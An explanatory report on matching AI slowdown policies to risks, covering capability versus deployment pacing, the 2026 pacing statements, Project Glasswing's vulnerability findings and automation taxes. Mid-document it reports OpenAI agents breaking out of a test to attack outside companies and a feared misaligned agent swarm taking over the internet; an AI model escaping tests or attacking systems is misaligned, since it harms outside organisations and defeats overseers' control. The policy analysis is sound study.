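# Which Kind of AI Slowdown Addresses Which Risk

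## What can be slowed, and the claim that each risk needs its own limit

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the speed at which AI systems improve, reach the public or spread through the economy. Governments can impose one by law or by tax, and developers can adopt one by agreement or on their own. Proposals differ in what they would slow. Capability pacing slows the improvement of the most capable AI models, including models that their developers never release. For example, a government might cap the computing power going into AI research. Deployment pacing slows the release of existing models or the spread of their use, as when a government taxes companies for running AI models in place of staff.

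Supporters of an AI slowdown cite many risks, including cyberattacks, unemployment and loss of control of AI systems. A common view is that these risks call for different limits, with slower deployment mainly helping with misuse, job loss and social adjustment, and slower capability growth mainly helping with misalignment and loss of control. Whether this is right depends on how each harm comes about, and therefore on how a model gets from the developer's data centre to its users.

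### From training to wide use

A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind begins with research, in which staff, and increasingly AI models, run experiments, generate data and then train a large model. The computing power used for all of this is called research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a Substack post by felipecalerof, estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of it. On that estimate, a cap on the size of single training runs would leave most of the research unaffected. It would not directly slow the search for better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. To slow that search, a regulator would have to limit total research compute or restrict the supply of chips and data centres.

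Companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that this period lasts weeks to months for companies' best models. During that time, the model may write code and run experiments that help train its successor. A limit at this stage can restrict which models are allowed to do AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, for this research.

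Public release is the next stage that can be slowed. If the developer offers the model through an app or a programming interface, the model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter them, and nobody can recall them. A limit on release can set the date, the conditions, or who gets access first. Many proposals use a safety gate, a rule that development or release may continue only after the developer has met a stated safety standard. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability, during which others can prepare defences.

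Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more users, firms and developers, takes time after a model is released. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advances in AI methods, the building of applications and their adoption happen on different timescales. Every use of a model requires inference, the running of the trained model, so a government can slow diffusion by taxing or capping inference. It can also restrict particular uses, such as those in schools or hospitals. felipecalerof prefers a tax that applies only to models above a set capability, because a flat tax on all AI output would also fall on weaker systems that help workers do their jobs.

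Some limits apply to more than one stage. A moratorium on new data centres would restrict the computing power available for both training and serving customers. It would also restrict specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which is one reason felipecalerof opposes it.

### A notation for the argument

Four letters make the comparison easier to follow. They are an aid to exposition, and nobody measures all four on a common scale.

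| Symbol | Meaning | Limits and measures that act on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| C | Best capability inside any developer, released or not | Caps or taxes on research compute; rules on which models may do AI research |
| P | Best capability available to the public | Delayed or restricted release |
| U | Intensity of use | Taxes on inference; rules for particular sectors |
| D | State of defences and alignment knowledge | Funding or requirements for safety work; time in which to do it |

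If developers release everything after a lag of L months, P at time t equals C at time t − L, and when C grows by g points a month, the gap between them is g × L. With growth of one point a month and a lag of two months, the public is two points behind. If a regulator stretches the lag to six months, the gap widens to six points, whereas halving the growth rate and leaving the lag at two months narrows it to one point. Both measures leave the public with weaker models at a given date than it would otherwise have had, but they move the gap between insiders and outsiders in opposite directions.

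D needs time to grow, and a month of preparation helps more at some levels of capability than at others. felipecalerof uses the term "critical window" for the range just below the dangerous level, where preparation helps most. For alignment, that may be when models are similar enough to dangerous ones for researchers to run informative experiments on them, and capable enough to help with the work. A limit can also cause trouble later, because chips and algorithms may keep improving while it holds. This unused potential, called an overhang, speeds progress once the limit ends.

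### The risks to be tested

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as a cyberattack or the release of an engineered virus. The person needs a poorly defended target and access to a sufficiently capable model. Fist and Khan point out that defenders can use a new model to find and patch software flaws before attackers get hold of it, but that biology has no equally convenient defence.

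Job loss occurs when employers use AI to do work they used to pay people to do. Its speed matters as well as its eventual size, because workers need time to retrain or move and governments need time to set up support.

Social disruption covers the wider strain on institutions when AI use spreads faster than the rules and habits that govern it. Schools have to decide what purpose essays still serve, and courts what counts as evidence. Competition may also push firms and armies to hand decisions to systems that act too fast for anyone to check.

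Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. That happens only if training produces a model with unintended aims, the developer misses them or fails to fix them, and the model is capable enough to act on them and resist correction, all of which can occur without a public release.

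Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group uses superior AI to dominate everyone else. Fist and Khan connect it with the gap between C and P. A company whose private models are far ahead of the public's could gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion, or could become enormously rich. They call the concern speculative for AI, but cite the United Fruit Company's part in a Guatemalan coup as an example of what powerful companies have done without it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) raises a related concern about remedies that restrict advanced AI to a favoured few. A badly chosen limit could therefore itself concentrate power.

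### The claim and how to test it

The simplest version of the claim divides AI development into training, deployment and diffusion, and assigns misalignment to training, misuse to deployment, and systemic risks such as mass displacement of workers to diffusion. In the notation above, loss of control rises with C, misuse with P, and job loss and social disruption with U, while a higher D reduces all of them. Concentration of power doesn't belong to any one stage, though C − P is the natural candidate for its cause. Even people who find this division useful consider it too tidy, since the risks may arrive together or out of order, and a misaligned system could do its damage through the same cyberattack a criminal would choose.

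There is still a good argument for giving each risk its own limit. If a developer trains a very capable model and keeps it locked up, no outsider can use it to attack a hospital and no outside employer can replace staff with it. But the developer's own people are still exposed to whatever the training has produced, and so is everyone else if the model gets out. If all frontier training stopped tomorrow, firms would go on adopting the models already on sale, perhaps for years, and workers would go on losing jobs to them. A limit at the wrong stage would leave the harm largely in place while still imposing its burdens.

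On the alignment half of the argument, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that researchers need enough time at each stage of development to make sure the next stage is safe, even if AI systems do most of the research. Delaying a release gives them that time only if the developer also delays building the next model.

felipecalerof makes the most explicit case for matching limits to risks, and adds a rule about the type of limit. A policymaker should first aim at the layer of the technology from which the harm comes, and then choose an instrument that suits the way the harm grows. Where harm arrives suddenly past some threshold, as in a loss of control, a hard cap is the better fit. Where it increases smoothly, as unemployment might, a tax lets the most valuable uses continue and prices out the rest. The resulting package is a cap and a progressive tax on research compute,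 a backstop cap on training runs, and a separate tax on the deployment of highly capable models to deal with job loss.

One kind of finding that would count against the claim is that a risk depends on a different variable from the one usually paired with it. felipecalerof's own package may contain an example, since it uses limits on research compute to address catastrophic misuse as well as misalignment. The reasoning is that the worst misuse comes much more from models being more capable than from their being more widely used. If that is correct, the common pairing of misuse with deployment is wrong for the gravest attacks, though the general advice to target the source of the harm still holds.

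The other is a limit that moves several variables at once. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers devote at least, say, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers. That would slow C by leaving less computing power for research, and it could raise U because the companies would have a lot of capacity to sell. The group's rule about older models would also slow research, and it would probably give the public access to new models before companies could use them to build the next generation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, describes an illustrative company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Someone worried mainly about jobs might think this change would make things worse.

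Capability pacing eventually slows growth in P as well as C, and probably in U, because the public cannot use a model that nobody has built. A defender of the claim can accept this and reply that capability pacing is a roundabout way to protect a call-centre worker whose employer is installing last year's model. So a limit should be judged by how much it affects a risk, how soon, and what else it disturbs.

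### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The situation changed in 2026, when leading developers came to believe they were close to automating AI research itself. They could not predict how this would affect the speed of progress.

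On 28 July 2026 employees of those developers published a statement titled Pacing the Frontier. It had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to a count quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the early signatories included about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and almost 10% of Anthropic's staff.

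The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, arguing that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin, so the request was narrower than much of the commentary implied. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

The signatories also did not say exactly which dangers the extra time was for. They wrote of the need to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, because it let people with quite different fears sign. The number of signatures is therefore not evidence that the signatories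 agreed about which risk slower capability growth would reduce.

Later statements differed on the purpose of a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to slow AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is an argument for restraining C so that D can catch up across society, well beyond alignment. Fist and Khan kept closer to the usual division. If pacing proves necessary, they would restrict the riskiest kinds of automated research and shift talent and computing power towards safety work and faster diffusion. In early September, the state legislators behind three American AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate on pacing, citing unsolved problems of alignment, in a letter published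 by the New York State Assembly (2026).

In the middle of that month, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as risks of AI. He calls for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Companies would continue training, but they would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

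Two developments had persuaded Amodei. He said AI progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. And in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

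Amodei also explained why he had not favoured a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so there was little to learn from studying their alignment. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is the critical-window argument, and it fits the standard pairing of capability limits with loss of control. Amodei adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use the technology. That further benefit is plausible, but the argument is looser and does not show that slower capability growth would do much about disruption from models already in use.

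His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such coordination. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

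In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of technology and politics, objects to Amodei more than to the aim of his plan. He grants that Amodei is probably sincere and that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, and argues that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He especially doubts the proposal for evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing, working beside far better-paid Anthropic staff, would end up applying for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

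Karpf somewhat overstates how much Amodei relies on self-regulation, since Amodei also calls on governments to make evaluators compulsory at other frontier companies. The enforcement problem remains, and it is greater for some limits than for others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but only the company and whoever it lets in know how much computing power it spent on research last month and which model did the work. A voluntary limit on C therefore depends much more on the inspectors' independence than a limit on P does.

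## Misuse: how much protection a delayed or restricted release gives

Limiting a model's release gives only temporary protection against misuse, because other developers catch up and some publish their models' weights. A delay therefore helps only to the extent that defenders use it to make attacks harder.

With software, the process begins when a developer's tests show that a new model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws. The developer keeps the model from the public but gives it to selected defenders, such as the companies that make operating systems, browsers and network equipment. The defenders run the model on their own code, check which of its findings are real and write patches, which their customers then install. When the developer later releases the model, or a competitor releases a similar one, attackers can search the same code but will find fewer usable flaws. In the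 notation introduced earlier, the developer holds P down while D rises.

The developer controls only the start of this process. A hospital that puts off a security update for a year gains nothing from the flaw having been found early.

### The adaptation buffer

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, makes the best-known case for using delays in this way. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but objects that the controls could not last, because training a model to any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper.

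Toner separates policies aimed at frontier models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Frontier models need enormous computing clusters, so a government can identify the few companies able to build them. But a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox is still dangerous after better models exist, and each year more people can afford to train one. Toner writes that a task which needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. A government determined to contain such a capability would have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less able to contain it over time.

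*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If that rate continued, costs would halve about every seven months, and a capability that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million four years later.

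Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. She counts this buffer from when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, which Toner supports for limited periods. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a danger earlier, for instance by running trials of how much a model helps novices with biological weapons. OpenAI had already written that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, so Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun.

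Her suggestions for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. She does not promise that this will be enough, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI. She also excludes loss of control from her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in criminal hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

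### Where a delay acts in the chain of harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe five stages by which AI leads to harm: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails tailored to particular people.

| Link | In a phishing attack on an arms manufacturer | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds a model that writes convincing emails | Don't build it, or train it to refuse such requests |
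| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Release it in stages; keep it on the developer's servers; ban abusers |
| Use | A criminal sends emails to the manufacturer's staff | Make staff contact details harder to find; punish offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one and lets the criminal into the company's systems | Train staff; flag suspicious emails; restrict access to sensitive files |
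| Wider impact | The criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign state | Plant false documents; make it less attractive for experts to work for that state |

A delayed release slows a model's diffusion. Its benefit lasts only as long as the delay, unless someone uses that time to strengthen protections against misuse and its harms after the model has spread. These protections, which Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, also work against misuse of other developers' models and leave legitimate users free to benefit from the technology.

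Adaptation can outpace the spread of a technology. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But people had been driving for decades by then, and defenders of computer systems in 2026 had to work much faster.

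### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The largest trial of this approach so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. The company gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the launch in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

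Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

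Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

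On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the much larger totals that Anthropic published in October. Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and open-source scanning found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the verified vulnerabilities were rated high or critical. Anthropic took the figures from a survey of only some partners and expected the true effect to be at least five times larger.

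Outsiders can check only the open-source part, and they disagree about it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, calls this a staggering failure.

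Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these numbers with Anthropic's dashboard and found the criticism partly justified. The dashboard shows that 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic reported, or 12%, were later patched, including some where the maintainer never replied. Since maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about, 12% is a fairer estimate of the share fixed than VulnCheck's figure of under 1%, though it is still low.

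The quality of the reports is part of the problem. Maintainers had agreed to receive nearly 5,000 reports that no human had reviewed, so they had to check them themselves. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. In late October, because so many reports were arriving, they began requiring that low- and medium-severity flaws be reported publicly. Attackers can now read about those flaws at the same time as the developers.

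### The restrictions of June 2026

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release at this level, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either.

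On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases but objects that this order lacked a transparent process and a sound technical basis.

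Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order was prompted by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

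Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, attackers could still get everything the reported technique would have given them, while the order took Mythos 5 away from defenders. The order also sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone attacks or protects computer systems.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier succeeded more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

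OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction, going first to around 20 companies with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (26 June 2026). OpenAI said it had agreed to this at the government's request but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. By 8 July the administration had lifted the restrictions after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those twelve days gave officials more time to test the model but gave defenders little time to repair anything, since a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average.

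### How much harm the delay prevented

Nobody has measured how many attacks Glasswing prevented, and we can't infer it from the number of flaws discovered. Glasswing prevented an attack only if it led defenders to fix a flaw that an attacker would otherwise have found and used, and users installed the fix in time. The delay in releasing Mythos contributed only if the attacker would have needed Mythos to find that flaw.

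In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to judge. There is some evidence against him. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla's results also improved sharply with Mythos, though it was testing a different version of Firefox and may have searched harder. But Anthropic says that models already on sale can find many flaws, and its business customers used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks, so some of Glasswing's repairs would have happened without Mythos.

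VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting only two, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But successful early patching would also keep the number of exploited flaws low. The count omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix quietly in their own products, and there is no comparison group of flaws that attackers could have found with Mythos while defenders could not. The evidence supports the claim that defenders repaired many serious flaws sooner than they otherwise would have, but it is not enough to estimate how much damage they avoided.

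### How the protection runs out

The most predictable threat to a buffer is that another developer will release a similar model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. The earliest date in that range, 2 December 2026, has now passed. The forecast covers companies that keep their weights private as well as those that publish them, so it is only a rough guide to how long open-weight models will take to catch up, which may be longer.

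Publishing a model's weights ends the protection of a delayed release more completely than offering the model through an app, because small teams can cheaply remove many of the safeguards from published weights. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that monitoring for help with chemical or biological weapons fails once capable models run on local hardware. A government could try to prevent every such release, but an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken great effort even though governments could control a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium.

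Competitors can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A public release makes this much easier because anyone can collect them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, says that perhaps the biggest downside of releases is that they help competitors' research, including through distillation. Holding a model back can therefore lengthen the buffer both by making attackers wait for someone else's model and by giving the competitors building that model less to learn from.

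The buffer from a delayed release can end suddenly if someone steals or leaks the model's weights. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Partners who use a model on the developer's servers never receive the weights, so they have no copy to leak. But a hacker or an employee might still steal the weights from the developer during the delay.

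### Comparing the lag with the time needed to patch

Suppose that checking and reporting a flaw in an open-source program takes 30 days. Writing the patch takes another 14 days, the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws. Under the usual industry rules, users then have about 45 days to install the update before the finder publishes the details. The whole process takes 89 days, so with a six-month lag (180 days), defenders could deal with any flaw they found in the first 91 days.

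A delayed or restricted release works only if reported flaws don't sit in a backlog waiting for patches. Maintainers patched 629 of the reported flaws between the launch of Glasswing on 7 April and 2 November, or about 90 a month. Another 4,458 had no patch. At the same rate, clearing them would take roughly four years, but Anthropic forecast that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months. Maintainers would have to work about four times as fast to finish within 12 months, and about eight times as fast to finish within six.

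The real backlog is in one sense smaller, because some reports are mistaken or too trivial to fix, and many of the rest may have been new in November. Even if half the reports needed no action, the work would take two years. The backlog is also growing, because Anthropic has confirmed more flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The comparison looks much better for organisations that own their code and can pay engineers. Mozilla fixed its 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. A few months' delay may be ample for organisations like Mozilla but far too short for a volunteer who maintains a library that thousands of companies depend on. Paying for more maintainers and reviewers could help the volunteer more than another month or two of secrecy, and it would continue to help after the delay ended.

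### Why biology is different

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that Mythos revealed. The case for delay is different for biological risks because, as Fist and Khan observed, biology has no defence as convenient as a software patch. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. That is at least seven times the longest lag in Anthropic's forecast. Regulators can act much faster in an emergency, as they did with Covid vaccines, but someone must first develop a drug or vaccine for them to approve, and factories must then produce it.

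Some preparations are quicker. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease surveillance and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening seems especially useful because it would stop an attacker who had already obtained an unrestricted model. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, it acts on use rather than diffusion.

Refusals work better in biology than in cybersecurity. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code, so a model that refuses the criminal often refuses the engineer too. But few people who protect the public from disease need instructions for making a virus more deadly. *Beware delaying public deployment* also argues that biology probably favours the attacker more than cyber does, but that refusals can reduce the risk with less harm to defenders. Still, a model that knows or says less about virology is less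 useful to students and to scientists working on treatments.

For cyber work, Anthropic has tried to solve the problem by checking who the user is, and it now offers vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks in which the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the lowest level of access. They blocked none for teams approved to simulate attacks, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A developer can therefore withhold a capability from the public for a long time and still let defenders use it. Neither this arrangement nor refusals in biology will restrict someone running a comparable open-weight model.

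### When slower capability growth is needed

Delaying a release is enough when defenders can finish the important work before attackers get a comparable model from anyone. That is plausible for large software companies with early access, but much less so for old hospital equipment, volunteer projects or vaccines. A single developer also cannot extend defenders' head start indefinitely by waiting. If a competitor will publish a similar model in eight months, holding back for 18 months protects no better against attackers than holding back for eight.

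Slower capability growth can lengthen the buffer, but the effect depends on who slows down. Suppose a dangerous capability lies three points above the best current model, and researchers can already see it coming. The leading developer improves by one point a month. A follower that publishes its weights is six points behind the leader and improves at the same speed. The leader gives its model to defenders as soon as it reaches the dangerous level, while attackers have to wait for the follower's model.

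| | Leader reaches the dangerous level | Follower reaches it | Time defenders have the model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| Only the leader halves its speed | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Both halve their speed | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

If only the leader slows down, attackers get the capability on the same date as before, and defenders lose three months of work with the model. If the follower slows down too, society has 18 months instead of nine to prepare after it first sees the danger coming, and defenders have the model for 12 of those months. The example assumes that the follower is independent. A follower that relies on distilling the leader's models would also slow down somewhat, so the outcome of a one-sided slowdown lies between the last two rows.

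This partly supports felipecalerof's choice to address catastrophic misuse by limiting research compute. Where defences take years, as with vaccines, delaying release by a few months cannot provide enough time, but slower growth across all developers near the frontier might. For most cyber risks, restricting release while patching much faster is a more direct and less disruptive remedy.

The AI Futures Project's post argues that long delays help against misuse in the near term, have an unclear effect over roughly one to five years and are probably harmful after that. A delay widens the gap between private and public models, prevents most defenders from using the new model and hides its risks from the public. If a much stronger model then arrives all at once, society may be less prepared than if it had met each improvement in turn. The post considers the risk of catastrophe from models at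 the level of Mythos quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The Glasswing results make that conclusion hard to accept for software, where maintainers were already asking for more time. But the objection to delay gets stronger the longer a delay continues after defenders have done what they can.

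## Job loss: slowing the use of AI in the economy

Job loss comes from ordinary employers using AI lawfully, so vetting users and refusing dangerous requests don't prevent it. To slow job loss, a government has to slow the rate at which employers put AI to work, which is U in the notation above. The case for doing so requires only that people lose jobs faster than they can find or train for new ones, not that AI leaves them permanently without work.

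### Why speed matters as well as the total

Suppose AI forces 10% of workers to change jobs, and the economy can re-employ 1% of the workforce a year on top of its normal hiring. If the losses are spread evenly over two years, 5% of the workforce lose their jobs each year and 1% find new ones. The backlog of people without work then grows by four percentage points a year and peaks at 8% of the workforce.

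| Losses spread over | Lose jobs each year | Find new jobs each year | Peak backlog | Average wait for a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 1% | 8% | 4 years |
| 5 years | 2% | 1% | 5% | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 1% | 1% | None | None |

The last displaced worker starts a new job at the end of year ten, no matter how fast the losses come. Slower displacement lets people stay in their old jobs until new ones exist, but it doesn't create the new jobs sooner.

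The result depends heavily on the re-employment rate. If the economy could re-employ 5% of the workforce a year, there would be no backlog even if the displacement took only two years, and slowing down would only postpone the benefits of AI. If new jobs never appeared, slowing down would postpone the backlog without shrinking it.

Past experience suggests that workers move to new kinds of work slowly. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) estimates that American workers in routine jobs that machines could do moved to unaffected work at a rate of only 2.7% a year. If 10% of the workforce held such jobs, about 0.3% of the workforce would move each year, well below the 1% in the example. But many of those workers kept their jobs at lower pay, so they may have had less reason to move than someone with no job.

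*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing AI use, points to the first industrial revolution. From about 1790 to 1830, output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. People eventually found work in the new factories, but the stagnation lasted about forty years, which is most of a working life.

### How much economic models would slow automation

Economists have built models to calculate how much a government should slow automation. The best-known models cover the machines and software that took over routine work from the 1980s onwards, and they support a temporary tax, though for different reasons.

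Lehr and Restrepo divide the economy into "islands", each representing a kind of work. A new technology arrives on some of them and gets cheaper over time. Workers there can move elsewhere, but only at a slow, steady rate. Until they move, they compete with the machine, so their pay falls to what the machine would cost:

wage in a disrupted job = (1 + tax rate) / machine productivity

If the wage before the disruption is 1 and machine productivity reaches 1.25, the wage falls to 0.80. A 10% tax on the machine raises it to 0.88. The tax also reduces economic output somewhat, so the best rate balances that loss against the value of extra income to workers who have not yet moved to other work. The best rate is higher when machines lower wages sharply, when the affected workers have no savings, and when few of them have moved. It falls to zero once they have all moved, because the tax no longer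 protects anyone.

When the model is applied to American routine jobs from 1986, it gives an initial tax of 7–16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. The lowest tax path falls to 2.5% by 2010. With no tax, automation makes workers in disrupted jobs 1–3% worse off, measured as a change in consumption, and everyone else 8% better off. The best tax improves the disrupted workers' result by two to four percentage points and lowers everyone else's gain by one or two. If workers can save, the best policy is close to an adaptation buffer for jobs, holding off automation almost entirely for about five years so that they can prepare.

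Lehr and Restrepo also apply their method to Colombia, which cut its tariffs drastically over two years starting in 1990. They conclude that a quarter of the original protection should still have been in place ten years later. The actual speed of the cuts would have been justified only if workers had left the affected industries at 20% a year, but the evidence suggests they left at about 3%.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. A displaced worker who expects to earn more after retraining would like to borrow against that income, but lenders rarely allow it. Money now is therefore worth much more to the worker than money in ten years. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate and ignore how automation lowers workers' wages in the meantime, so they automate too early.

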